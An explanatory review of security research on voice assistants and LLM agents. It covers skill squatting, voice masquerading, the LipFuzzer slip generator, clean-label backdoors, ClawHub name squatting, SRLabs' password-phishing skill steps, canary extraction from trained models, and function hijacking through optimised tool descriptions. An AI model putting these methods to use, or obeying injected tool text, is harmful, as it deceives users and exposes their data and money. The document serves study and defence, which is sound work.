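People quit the imitators immediately at least five times as often as the comparison skill, as one would expect if they realized from the welcome message that they were in the wrong place. More than a fifth of the requests that the imitators couldn't serve were for sounds that only the popular skill offered. This is good evidence that real customers ended up in the wrong skill without being prompted. How often this happened is unknown, because nobody knows how many people said "sleep sounds please" and reached the original.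 Some users may also have wanted any sleep sounds rather than a particular skill, which is less likely when someone asks for their bank.

To estimate how many skills had a close neighbour, the team used an edit distance that adds up costs for changed sounds instead of counting changed letters. Replacing one sound with another costs less if the two often stand in for each other in a dictionary's alternative pronunciations:

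$$WC(\alpha,\beta)=1-\frac{SF(\alpha,\beta)+SF(\beta,\alpha)}{F(\alpha)+F(\beta)}$$

Here $F$ counts how often a sound occurs and $SF$ counts how often one replaces the other. If two sounds occur 900 and 600 times and replace each other 300 times (invented figures), the cost is 1 − 300/1,500, or 0.8.

By this measure, 4,718 of 19,670 third-party Alexa skills (24%) had a neighbour at a distance of 1 or less. The limit was cautious, since the names Alexa had confused in the earlier tests were 1.8 apart with synthetic voices and 3.4 with human ones. The count includes skills with identical names, and without those it falls to 2,630 (13%).

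Most of these similar names are probably coincidences, since many hobbyists have had the same ideas, such as a skill for cat facts. But "me a dog fact", published alongside the popular skill "dog fact", is hard to explain that way because the name makes sense only as part of "tell me a dog fact". The team also found a scuba-diving trivia skill and a soccer skill that both used the name "space geek", a name shared by 18 skills about the universe. This could be an attempt to attract users of the space skills, or two developers may have copied a template and forgotten to change the name.

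### Skills that pretend to hand over

A malicious skill doesn't need a confusable name if users open it for some other reason. While a skill is open, Alexa's own functions are out of reach, so even most attempts to leave go to the skill. Zhang, Mi and colleagues call the resulting attack voice masquerading. For example, a user playing a quiz says "open True Bank", and the quiz skill replies "Welcome to True Bank" in the same synthetic voice and carries on the conversation.

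The attack relies on a common misunderstanding. In the survey, about a quarter of owners had tried to open one skill while using another, and about half had tried to change the volume, although neither platform supported such switches. Nothing on the device shows users their mistake. *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (2019) points out that the coloured light on an Echo indicates whether the device is listening or speaking, but not which skill is involved.

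Google Assistant announced a new skill by saying "Sure, here is", followed by the skill's name, and playing a special sound. Researchers recorded the announcement and had their own skill play it back, and participants couldn't tell the recording from the real announcement.

A skill can also pretend to close. When a user said "stop" or "cancel", Alexa asked the running skill to end itself but didn't force it to. Only "exit" made Alexa close the skill by force. Of the Alexa owners surveyed, 91% said "stop" and 14% said "exit". A malicious skill could say "Goodbye" and then play a silent recording, which kept it running for up to 192 seconds on Alexa and 384 on Google Assistant. If the device picked up any speech in that time, the skill received it and could start another silent recording. Most owners would not have noticed, because 78% judged whether a skill had stopped by a farewell or by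 silence, not by the device's light. Such a skill might then ask for or overhear private information, including passwords.

The researchers counted how often their skills in the public store could have masqueraded, but they didn't carry out the attack. Of the 9,582 requests the skills received, 52 were attempts to open another skill, or about one in 184, and 485 were attempts to stop. Attempts to switch were rare, but a skill can wait for one, and some users were so sure they could switch this way that they cursed Alexa when it didn't work.

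### Slips of the tongue, generated by machine

So far the attacker has had to guess which names people will get wrong. Zhang, Xu and colleagues wrote a program, LipFuzzer, that automates this. A fuzzer feeds a system large numbers of altered inputs to find ones it mishandles. Random changes to a spoken command would mostly produce things nobody says, so LipFuzzer bases its changes on how people misspeak.

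The team collected 498 pieces of such knowledge from linguistic research and English-teaching websites, with 53 about sounds, 264 about words and 181 about grammar. For example, people sometimes swap word endings, saying "He packs two trunked" instead of "He packed two trunks", and people use regional words, as when a Minnesotan says "hotdish" for a main course. The team rewrote each piece as a logical rule, such as "the endings -ed and -s can change places".

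The researchers then turned the rules into graphs called Bayesian networks. Each point in the graph is a feature of speech, such as a word ending in "-ed", and an arrow leads to what a speaker might say instead, such as the same word ending in "-s". Each arrow has a probability, which the researchers set by recording volunteers repeating sentences that contained the feature and counting how often they made the slip.

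To attack a skill, LipFuzzer splits one of the developer's example commands from the store into sounds, words and grammatical forms. It looks each of them up in the graphs and follows the arrows until the probability drops below a cut-off. Each surviving path yields an altered command, which a speech synthesiser says to a real device. The altered command counts as effective if the assistant fails to do what the original would have done.

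In a test on 1,104 commands from popular skills, a probability cut-off of 0.483 removed about half of the slips and raised the share that were effective from 42.5% to 59.5%. LipFuzzer still produced nearly ten slips per command, while sixty volunteers who were asked to act as developers and imagine how users might misspeak came up with about two.

Before running the program on whole stores, the team checked whether faulty transcription was to blame for failed commands. Forty volunteers tried 30 Alexa skills, repeating names and commands from memory. Of 312 usable recordings, 119 (38%) failed to reach the intended skill or function. Pairs of workers transcribed these recordings and agreed on the words in 109 of them. When a clear synthetic voice read those 109 transcripts, 84 (77%) failed again. Accents and poor pronunciation accounted for most of the other 25.

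Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the intent classifier contributes most to the problem. The experiment rules out bad audio for the 84, but in many of those cases the speaker had said something other than the skill's name. One person asked for "Thirty Two Money Tip with Nick Truth" when the name ends in "Nick True". Even a perfect transcript would contain "Truth", and no skill has that name. Alexa required nearly exact names for installation, so it failed to guess what the speaker meant. A human shop assistant would probably have guessed correctly. The 38% is also likely to be higher than the rate in daily life, since people don't normally recite the names of skills they have just read for the first time.

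### What 715 vulnerable skills means

The team then ran LipFuzzer on every example command it could collect from the two stores.

| | Alexa | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Skills examined | 32,892 | 2,328 |
| Slips generated | 497,059 | 11,390 |
| Skills flagged as potentially vulnerable | 26,790 (81%) | 2,295 (99%) |
| Skills sampled for a test on a real device | 1,000 | 200 |
| Sampled skills verified as vulnerable | 715 (71.5%) | 59 (29.5%) |

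LipFuzzer flagged a skill if it could generate at least one slip for one of the skill's commands. It can do that for nearly any English phrase of a few words, so the figures of 81% and 99% indicate little about security.

The researchers verified their figures by playing slips to the assistants. They counted a slip as effective, and the skill as vulnerable, even if Alexa answered "I can't find that skill". In that case the user reached no skill and nobody intercepted anything, but an attacker could publish a skill under the misspoken name. The researchers regard the percentages as lower bounds because they did not count cases where the assistant stayed silent. That is reasonable for estimating how often a slip misses its target, but for interception, the 715 is a count of opportunities an attacker could use.

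With around ten plausible slips per command, an attacker might have to publish several skills to catch a useful share of one bank's customers. The team also tested only commands that install or open a skill, because they couldn't automatically judge responses inside one. Alexa seems to have handled variations better inside skills. When the team tried variations of "ask PayPal to check my balance", such as "checking my balance", Alexa handled all of them correctly. Short, distinctive names were also safer. LipFuzzer found only two slips for installing PayPal but several for a game called "Skyrim Very Special Edition", which people could easily shorten to "Skyrim Special Edition".

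The team demonstrated interception once, on a bank skill it had built. It used LipFuzzer's suggestions to create four malicious skills and uploaded them to the Alexa store. It then recorded 30 volunteers speaking the bank skill's example commands and played the recordings to Alexa, which opened three of the four malicious skills. The paper doesn't give the number of volunteers whose commands opened a malicious skill, so the success rate is unknown. Still, the test showed that ordinary people trying to reach one skill were sent to others already in the public store, a claim the 715 can't support.

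### Changing what the model learns

Data poisoning changes the matching models through the examples they learn from, whereas skill squatting only adds a new candidate. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes attacks that mislabel examples, which make a model worse in general, from backdoors, which leave it accurate except when an input contains a trigger. In text, the trigger can be a word, a sentence or a style of writing. In the running example, an attacker might add requests to transfer money that include the word "kindly" and are labeled PayBill. Ordinary tests would miss the backdoor unless they happened to include that word.

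Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems*, put a backdoor in a spoken language understanding (SLU) model that converts speech directly to a structured command. They used a public collection of about 30,000 short recordings, each labelled with an action, an object and a location, in effect an intent with two slots. The trigger was a short car horn. After poisoning, the model should label the action in "activate the lights in the kitchen" as "deactivate" when a horn sounds in the background, and process the command normally when there is no horn.

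The simple version of the attack takes recordings of "activate", adds the horn and changes the label to "deactivate". Anyone who listens to such a recording and reads its label will notice the error. The clean-label version avoids this with a roundabout method:

1. Take recordings in which the speaker really says "deactivate".
2. Add a slight disturbance that makes a copy of the model classify them as "activate".
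3. Add the horn, and leave the correct label in place.

The model trained on these recordings learns to associate the combination of "activate" features and a horn with the label "deactivate". The table shows the share of "activate" commands that the poisoned model reversed when the horn sounded.

| Share of eligible recordings poisoned | Wrong labels | Correct labels, recordings chosen at random | Correct labels, recordings already easy to confuse |
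|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.7% | 1.8% | not reported |
| 5% | 94.7% | 21.0% | 79.5% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 97.0% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 99.7% |

"Eligible" recordings are those with the relevant action, so 10% of them is a much smaller share of the whole collection. The poisoned models made errors on at most about 1.5% of the parts of ordinary commands, no more than clean models did. Choosing recordings that were already difficult for the copy of the model (last column) brought the success rate to 99.3% with only 1.5% of recordings poisoned.

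That last figure was the best result at shares below about 2.5%, where success varied erratically from less than 25% to nearly 100%. The researchers attribute this to randomness in training, such as the model's starting weights. An attacker can't choose those, and a company may train only once. The researchers also knew the victim model's design and training method and had the unpoisoned data to build their copy. The attack's success rate also fell sharply when the horn was much fainter in training.

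Newer designs that connect an audio component to a language model can also carry backdoors. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) used plain mislabelled data and found that the backdoor spread through the entire chain. It targeted transcription and guessing a speaker's gender, emotion or age, but not commands. For transcription, a single trigger had no effect, so it had to be repeated throughout the recording.

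Neither experiment involved a commercial assistant, and Wang and colleagues noted that outsiders have no direct access to those assistants' training data. The most plausible route is through an assistant that learns from its users. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (2019), by Amazon researchers, describes such a system for Alexa. If many people say "shift forty quid to Alice", get a useless answer and then say "transfer forty pounds to Alice", the system can learn to replace the first sentence with the second. It processes anonymised logs every day and rewrites transcripts before the intent classifier receives them. The rewrites apply across users, so in principle one group of people can change how the assistant interprets a stranger's words.

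Amazon's researchers have reported that this learning can go wrong without an attacker. According to *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), the system's rewrites influence the conversations it later learns from, and errors build up over time. A version that tracked how well each rewrite performed reduced defects by up to 31%. Hostile users could plausibly plant a rewrite on purpose, but neither paper tests this. They would presumably need many accounts making the same "correction", and Amazon has not published how many would be enough.

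### Skill registries in 2026

Assistants built on language models have their own skill stores, and name confusion has appeared there too. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine and takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Its skills are packages of written instructions, often with code, that the model reads when needed. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) counted 48,682 skills from 17,130 authors in OpenClaw's main registry, ClawHub, in March 2026. About 44% contained executable code.

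Each ClawHub skill has a display name, such as "Skill Vetter", and a unique identifier, such as "skill-vetter". When a user types "install skill vetter", the language model has to convert the name into the identifier. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, tested how often the model produced an identifier that nobody had registered and an attacker could therefore claim. They ran every combination ten times by hand.

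| What the researchers varied | Install requests | Led to an unregistered identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Four language models, all asked for "skill vetter" | 40 | 38 |
| Fourteen skills, one model | 140 | 127 |
| Three assistants, three skills, one model | 90 | 85 |

In the first test, the models never chose the right identifier. They asked for "vetter" in 38 cases and installed a different skill with a similar name in the other two. The requested skill was then the second most downloaded on ClawHub, with 212,000 installs. The researchers suggest that a model drops "skill" because ClawHub's installation guide, which it reads with each request, repeats the word so often that it looks like filler.

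The second cause is that skill authors often choose an identifier that differs from the display name. The skill listed as "Baidu Wenku AIPPT" has the identifier "ai-ppt-generator". Even if a user copies the title exactly, the model generates the plausible but wrong identifier "baidu-wenku-aippt", which anyone could register.

As in the "Coal" and "Call" problem, the error is predictable enough for an attacker to register the wrong name in advance. But here the language model introduced the error when it converted a correct name. There was no sound to mishear, and the user had made no mistake.

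The researchers picked the 14 skills to fit the two patterns, so the rate of 127 in 140 applies to names of this kind, not to the whole registry. Even among these skills, one called "setup automatik" was matched correctly eight times in ten.

Spira and colleagues published harmless copies of the original skills under the wrong identifiers, so anyone who installed one still got the skill they had asked for. They tested malicious versions only on their own machine. ClawHub replied that registering a name is not enough for an attack, because ClawHub automatically scans skills and blocks malicious releases. The researchers concede that their copies did not test those checks, but cite other work in which simple techniques got past them. ClawHub also said it was considering reserving risky names. OpenClaw closed the report because its security policy treats any skill the user installs as trusted,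 which doesn't address the problem that the user had asked for a different skill.

The same paper suggests that looking names up works better than recalling them. When coding assistants had to download a software project by name, the underlying models gave the wrong owner for 92% of requests for recent projects but for under 1% of requests for famous older ones, which had presumably been in their training data. One coding assistant found the right project 93% of the time when it searched the web first, but almost always failed when it didn't.

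Searching ClawHub is less reliable protection, because the ranking depends partly on each author's description of their skill. Three skills with Chinese documentation did not appear in the top ten results in English searches for their displayed names. A new skill with an English description could easily have outranked them.

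## How does manipulated understanding expose private information?

The models that pick the wrong skill or payee can also leak private information. An assistant can send a message to the wrong person or read an answer aloud in front of them. A skill can collect speech that its user never meant to share. An intent classifier or entity recogniser can retain parts of the private sentences it was trained on, and someone with a copy of the model may be able to recover those parts.

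### A recording sent to a contact

In May 2018, a woman in the Portland, Oregon, area got a call from one of her husband's employees in Seattle, who told her to unplug her Alexa devices immediately (Pullen, 2018, *Amazon Explains Why Woman’s Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded and Shared Her*). The employee had received an audio file of the family talking about hardwood floors, according to CBS News' *Amazon*. Amazon attributed the incident to a chain of four errors, as reported in Android Central's *An Amazon Echo sent someone's private conversation to one of their contacts* (2018).

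| Step | What the Echo needed | What it took from the background conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Wake word | "Alexa" | a word that sounded like it |
| Intent | a command | a "send message" request |
| Slot | an answer to "To whom?", which it asked aloud | a name in the customer's contact list |
| Confirmation | an answer to a second spoken question, whether the name was right | "right" |

Amazon called the string of events unlikely, but the errors probably weren't independent. Once the Echo had interpreted speech as a request to send a message, it listened for a name and then for a yes or a no, so ordinary talk only had to resemble one of a few acceptable answers. If the errors had been independent and each happened once in a hundred chances (an invented figure), the whole chain would happen once in 100 million. The confirmation question was the last safeguard, and it depended on the same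 microphone and background conversation as the earlier steps. If the Echo did ask both questions aloud, the family missed them.

Nobody attacked this family. To cause the same result deliberately, an attacker would need to get sound into the room, either by speaking or using a loudspeaker. They would have to disguise the commands only if somebody was listening. They would also need a contact whose messages they could read, and would have to answer the Echo's questions at the right moments. The family would have to say something private during the recording. A visitor could meet most of these conditions but could also just listen to the conversation. The attack makes more sense for someone who plays sound from far away, such as in a video, but that person can't hear whether the Echo has asked its question yet. If the assistant is built on a language model, an attacker may not need sound, because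 they can plant text in an e-mail to try to control who the recipient is (indirect prompt injection).

### An answer for whoever asks

An assistant can expose private information even when it interprets a command correctly, because the intent and slots describe the request but not who made it. In Tom's Guide's *How Alexa+ accidentally ruined my kid’s birthday*, a reporter describes how her ten-year-old said "Show recent orders" and Alexa+ displayed and read out her Amazon purchases, including his birthday presents, without requiring a code.

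She recommends setting up voice profiles so that Alexa can recognise members of the household. However, AIhub's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent* (2025) explains that Voice ID, Amazon's feature for telling voices apart, relies on saved recordings. Under a 2025 change, it stops working for customers who choose not to have their recordings saved. A family that wants Alexa to know whose calendar to read must therefore let Amazon keep their recordings.

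Warin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Alexa, Do Not Say That in Front of my Boss!*, write that current smart speakers typically give information in the same way regardless of where they are or who can hear them. They asked 944 owners in Germany and Singapore how much a speaker should reveal when different people are present. In one scenario, the user asks the speaker to transfer the children's allowance. The most discreet reply confirms the transfer, the next adds the amount, and the most revealing also adds the account numbers.

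After the researchers accounted for how close people felt to the person present, the odds of choosing a more revealing reply were 17% lower in front of a coworker than in front of a partner, and 30% lower in front of a boss. There was no clear difference between a friend and a partner. People were also much more guarded about money than about their location. People were responding to imagined situations, but their preferences suggest that any fixed reply will be too revealing in some company.

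*VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct test of disclosure by speech language models, which process sound directly and so could in principle recognise a voice. In each test, one synthetic voice tells the model a secret, and later the same voice or a different one asks about it. The first speaker sometimes tells the model not to share the secret with anyone, sometimes tells it to keep the secret "between us", and sometimes gives no instruction, as with a remark about worrying medical results. In the last two cases, the model should reveal the secret only to the speaker who shared it. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions in English.

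| Model | "Don't share it with anyone" | "Keep it between us" | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, given text with speaker labels | 97.3 | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, given sound | 79.9 | 66.1 | 55.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given sound | 81.4 | 76.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 41.4 | 48.3 | 50.2 |
| Kimi-Audio | 73.0 | 49.6 | 50.1 |
| Kimi-Audio after extra training | 88.1 | 83.9 | 77.6 |

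In the last two columns, a model that always or never reveals the secret scores about 50%, and most of the open models scored about that. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better but still told the secret to the wrong person about 23% of the time when the speaker had asked for confidentiality and 31% when the speaker had not. The models in the table had little trouble following a conversation between two people, answering 90% to 99% of questions correctly when the secret was replaced with a harmless fact.

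Voice processing seems to be a bigger barrier than common sense in the results of Wang, Liu and colleagues, although they conclude the opposite at one point. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 3 points lower on text when it had to infer that something was secret, but 22 to 30 points lower when it had to work out from the sound who was speaking. An attacker can exploit this weakness by using a similar voice, which lowered the model's score on "between us" secrets from 66.1 to 60.9.

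When 18 volunteers recorded some of the dialogues, the results were similar to those for synthetic voices. But the researchers tested models rather than finished assistants, and a company could add a separate voice check. They argue that such a check would either require every possible speaker to register or keep each person's conversations separate from everyone else's.

People who never speak to the assistant can also lose privacy, because its microphone picks them up. In *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs*, Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can ignore these bystanders, using 200 recordings of a main speaker with a bystander in the background. Pairs of volunteers recorded half of them on their own phones and laptops, and the researchers mixed the other half from meeting recordings, with the bystander 10 decibels quieter. They told each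 model to listen only to the main speaker and asked it multiple-choice questions about both people. For questions about the bystander, the right answer was "I don't know".

Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "I don't know" for 59% of the bystander questions, and GPT-4o's audio model did so for 45%. A pipeline that isolated the main speaker's voice, transcribed it and passed the text to GPT-4o did so for 49%. A high refusal rate doesn't necessarily make a model useful. One open model chose "I don't know" for 87% of the bystander questions but got only 33% of the questions about the main speaker right. Extra training brought two other open models to 94% and 96% on the bystander questions, and both stayed above 92% on the main speaker. Models may be more likely to answer multiple-choice questions than open ones, so the exact rates might not hold for voice assistants used at home.

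### Skills that collect too much

A skill receives an intent and its slots rather than audio, and only when the user's words fit one of its intents. Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues point out in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021) that stray speech therefore normally doesn't reach the developer. But the developer writes the intents, and an intent that begins with a common word and has a slot that accepts anything will pass on whole sentences.

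SRLabs' *Smart Spies* (2019), a report from the security company Security Research Labs, demonstrates how to use such an intent to steal a password:

1. The developer submits a harmless app, such as one that reads horoscopes, with a catch-all intent already in it.
2. After Amazon or Google has approved the app, the developer replaces its welcome message with a false error message. The user assumes that the app never opened.
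3. The app stays open but silent, because the developer has given it text that the speech synthesiser can't pronounce.
4. The app then announces a security update in the assistant's voice and asks for the user's password. The catch-all intent puts the answer in a slot and sends it to the developer.

In 2018, Zhang, Mi and colleagues had already described keeping a skill open with a silent recording. SRLabs showed that the platforms' reviews didn't prevent this. All eight of SRLabs's apps, four for each platform, passed, according to Wccftech's *Stories of Smart Spies*.

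SRLabs also built apps that eavesdropped after the user had said "stop". On Alexa, the skill appeared to exit but kept listening for several more seconds, capturing any sentence that began with a word the developer had chosen, such as "I". On Google Home, the app needed no such word and could send the developer a transcript of everything the device heard until there was a pause of at least 30 seconds, a limit the developer could extend.

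SRLabs reported the problems to both companies. When it tested again in December 2019, six weeks after publishing, the attacks still worked. Google closed this route on its devices in 2023 when it shut down third-party voice apps. The demonstrations showed that the method works technically but didn't measure how many people would say a password aloud to a speaker.

Lentzsch and colleagues examined why Amazon's review missed such changes. Amazon reviews a skill again if its intents or sample utterances change, but not if the developer changes the code on the server behind it. An attacker can therefore include an intent that the skill doesn't use until after the review. The researchers tested this with a trip-planning skill of their own. Once Amazon had approved it, they changed the server's replies so that the skill asked for a phone number, supposedly to text the itinerary to the user.

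An Alexa skill needs the user's permission to read the name, address, e-mail address or phone number in their Amazon account, and its developer must publish a privacy policy. But a skill can avoid both requirements by asking the user for the same details aloud. The researchers built such a skill, using Amazon's own slot type for phone numbers, and Amazon approved it.

To find out whether published skills did the same, they searched the descriptions in the American store for phrases such as "your phone number" and read the matches, which left 358 candidates. They then opened each by hand.

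| What happened when the researchers tried the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| asked aloud for protected data | 166 |
| obtained it another way, such as through a website | 3 |
| did not ask for it | 52 |
| opened but didn't work | 113 |
| was no longer in the store | 24 |

About 60% of the 169 skills that collected data had no privacy policy. The researchers call the count a cautious lower bound, since a skill's description wouldn't reveal a hidden purpose. They think most of these skills were harmless. Many were games, which have an obvious reason to ask for a player's name.

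Whether this counts as a security flaw is debatable, because users choose to answer the question. Lentzsch and colleagues argue that users may not know whom they are answering, because Amazon's own functions and outside skills speak in the same voice. Developer names in the store are also unreliable, since the researchers published skills as "Microsoft", "Samsung" and "Ring", and Amazon objected only when they tried "Philips". A user who reached such a skill through a confusable name would have few clues that anything was wrong. The permission system also protects users less than it appears to, since about 23% of the skills that did request permission had privacy policies that didn't fully cover the data they asked for.

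Amazon confirmed some of the problems and said it was working on countermeasures, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum, where some of the researchers worked. But spoken requests still bypass the permission system. Sabir, S.B. and colleagues (2026) write in *Privacy by Voice* that skills may ask for personal details in conversation without explicit consent. They cite an analysis of 65,000 Alexa skills in which 21.7% asked for data that their functions didn't justify, though only 18.6% of those requests were spoken.

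### Recovering sentences from a trained model

Private details can also end up in an assistant's training data. If someone says "my pin code is" followed by four digits, and a company trains a model on the transcript, the model may retain a trace of the digits. Intent classifiers and entity recognisers output only labels, so it isn't obvious how anyone could extract the digits.

*Canary Extraction in Natural Language Understanding Models* (Parikh, Dupuy and Gupta, 2022) describes a way to extract private information from these models. The researchers, two of whom worked at Amazon Alexa AI, tested the attack on phrases they had planted themselves, known as canaries. The term comes from *The Secret Sharer* (2018), an earlier paper on what neural networks memorise.

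1. They added a sentence such as "my pin code is" plus random digits to the training data, in some runs once and in others as many as 10,000 times. The sentence had its own intent, PinIntent, and its own slot for the digits.
2. They trained a model to predict intents and slots together.
3. They assumed an attacker who had the finished model, including all its internal weights, its vocabulary and its list of labels, but not the training data. The attacker also knew or guessed the opening words and the right labels.
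4. They kept the model fixed and searched for the missing digits that made it fit those labels best. Normal training does the reverse, keeping the sentences fixed and adjusting the model.

The search works by making many small improvements, but a digit can't change gradually from 3 to 4. The researchers therefore started with a blend of all ten digits in each position. Each digit $v$ in position $i$ has a score $z_{i,v}$, and its share of the blend is

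$$a_{i,v} = \frac{e^{z_{i,v}/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_{i,j}/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates and $T$ is a number called the temperature. The program feeds the blend to the model, measures the error, and adjusts the scores to reduce it. It also lowers the temperature as it goes, which pushes the blend towards a single digit. If there were only two candidates, with scores of 0.2 and 0.1, their shares would be 73% and 27% at the starting temperature of 0.1, and 88% and 12% at half that temperature. At the end, the attacker reads off the digit with the largest share in each position.

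The table shows how often the attack recovered the whole missing part from a model trained on the SNIPS commands.

| Missing part | Copies in the training data | Fully recovered | Chance of guessing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| four-digit PIN | 1 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| four-digit PIN | 1,000 | 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| six-digit PIN | 1,000 | 10% | 1 in a million |
| last seven digits of a phone number | 1 | 10% | 1 in 10 million |
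| all ten digits of a phone number | 1 to 2,000 | 0% | 1 in 10 billion |
| four random colour names | 1 | 33% | 1 in 20,736 |

Each rate comes from about ten attempts, so 10% means one success. Even one success is far more than chance would explain, but the rates are rough estimates. Partial recovery was more common. With 1,000 copies of a four-digit PIN, the attack got 82% of the individual digits right, compared with 10% for guessing.

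The set-up also made the attack easier than it would be in practice. Because PinIntent existed only for the planted sentence, the model learned that intent from a single PIN. In a real assistant, many customers' sentences would share an intent, and the search would probably produce a mixture of them or a typical example. The attacker also searched only among ten digits or twelve colours. The researchers weren't sure why the attack worked. Memorisation is the likely explanation, but the attack did best on SNIPS rather than on a smaller data set, which should have been easier to memorise, and it got worse beyond 1,000 copies of the planted sentence.

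They then tried three common training techniques as defences. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and early stopping ends training when the model no longer improves on held-out examples. The third technique gives the model information about each word's spelling, which makes the attacker's search harder. Each one alone cut full recovery to nearly zero, but partial recovery was sometimes still possible. With 1,000 copies, dropout alone did nothing to protect the colour names, and the attack still got 65% of them right. With all three together, the attack did about as well as guessing, and the model's ordinary performance barely changed.

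Many companies probably use some of these techniques already, because they also improve accuracy, but the results show only that the techniques stop this particular attack. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of planted phrases in language models, warns that a low risk of extraction under one test is not enough evidence of a low risk under another. It also cautions that recovering a planted phrase doesn't reliably show how exposed other training records are. Still, the basic finding doesn't depend on a single method. *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification* (2022) describes a different algorithm that extracted planted phrases from a model that sorts text by Reddit forum.

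Parikh and colleagues' attack needs the model's weights to calculate how each small change to the blend affects the error. Someone talking to a smart speaker could not carry it out, because they can observe only what the assistant does. The attack could be used by an employee, a thief who has copied the model, or a customer who receives the model itself, for instance inside an app that works offline.

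## Do assistants built on large language models remove the weakness?

They remove part of it. A large language model handles unusual phrasing better than a classifier with a fixed list, so crafted sentences like the ones that fooled Target Bank should work less often. But the model also reads tool descriptions, e-mails, calendar entries and anything else the assistant fetches, and an attacker who can insert text into any of these can influence what the assistant does. The attacker can succeed with a sentence that the model understands perfectly but should have ignored.

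### What the extra context helps with

Target Bank's classifier received one transcript and chose between three banking requests. A language model also receives the conversation so far, and it can always answer in words instead of calling a tool. If someone in the room says "I have spent my life doing this", the model can ask what they mean without choosing any request.

Small models choose tools well when nobody interferes. *Breaking MCP with Function Hijacking Attacks* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on 200 typed requests, each with two to four software functions to choose from. The models picked the right function 88% to 100% of the time. Three of them also chose correctly 96% to 99.8% of the time when another model had reworded the requests, which fits the gains on clumsy phrasing in other recent tests.

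Models that process sound directly may also be better at telling whether a remark is meant for them. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of audio-based assistants, describes SELMA, a system that uses one language model to detect the wake phrase, judge whether speech is addressed to the device and transcribe it. This directly tackles the problem Bispham identified, that older assistants had to treat everything they heard as relevant.

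Products are less impressive than these results suggest. Daniel Rausch, who runs Alexa at Amazon, told the podcast Automated (2026) that Alexa had moved from a deterministic system to one with more than 70 models. The technology reviewer pogueman gave Alexa+ 135 tasks and reported in *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment* that it got about half of them right. His count doesn't separate misunderstood commands from other faults.

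### One stream of text

A language model sees a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and everything the assistant knows has to go into it. Belkhiter and colleagues write the choice of a tool as a probability:

$$P(f_j \mid x_{1:s}), \qquad x_{1:s} = (\text{tool descriptions},\ \text{user's request})$$

Here $f_j$ is one of the available tools and $x_{1:s}$ is the whole input of $s$ tokens. In a working assistant, the input also includes the company's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and any text that tools have returned. Every token can change the probability, regardless of who wrote it.

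Developers label the parts of the input and train the model to give some of them priority. But the labels are tokens too, so the model follows this priority only because it was trained to, and it can fail to do so. According to *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the models cannot reliably distinguish a company's trusted instructions from untrusted input. The paper also reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection as the top vulnerability of applications that use these models.

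Speech makes it harder to know where an instruction came from. Wang and colleagues point out that an assistant can hear a command correctly without knowing who gave it, whether they were talking to the assistant, or whether they had the authority to give it. A character in a television drama could clearly say "transfer forty pounds to Alice". An assistant with a long-term memory might also store the remark under the wrong person's name and use it days later.

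The software around the model can limit the damage. *Aegis* (2026) tested attacks on voice agents in a simulated bank, IT help desk and logistics company. When the agents could reach the database only through predefined queries, attackers largely failed to get past identity checks or extract private data. They could still gain unauthorised privileges and waste the company's resources, because those attacks manipulated the agent's behaviour and did not need direct access to the data.

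### Descriptions that capture other tools' requests

A skill squatter has to guess which names people will mispronounce, whereas Belkhiter and colleagues' function hijacking attack is designed to capture requests unrelated to the attacker's tool. The attacker changes only the tool's description, which the model reads when choosing which tool to call. Other software ignores the description, so changing it breaks nothing.

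Suppose an assistant has a bank's transfer tool and a weather tool from another company. The attacker appends what looks like gibberish to the weather tool's description. When the user asks to transfer forty pounds to Alice, the model calls the weather tool. The researchers' program finds the gibberish as follows:

1. It puts 60 arbitrary tokens into the description, which is about 5% of everything the model reads.
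2. It measures how likely the model is to begin its reply with the name of the attacker's tool.
3. It uses the model's internal weights to find replacement tokens that should raise this probability, and keeps the best ones.
4. It repeats this hundreds of times. Once the model has written the name of the tool, it fills in the arguments by itself.

The program minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(\text{attacker's tool} \mid \text{input})$$

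For example, if the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.9 (invented figures), the loss falls from 6.9 to 0.1. Some models write out their reasoning before calling a tool and might detect the mismatch as they do so. For these models, the program targets a reply that starts with an empty reasoning section, so the model skips that step.

The table shows the results. A call is "valid" if it has the number and type of arguments that the attacker's tool requires, so the tool would run.

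| Model | Right tool, no attack | Attacker's tool | Attacker's tool, valid call | Attacker's tool, on unseen rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 97% | 88% | not reported |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 99% | 92% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96–97% | 100% | 92% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97–100% | 70% | 65% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98–99% | 82% | 73% | not reported |

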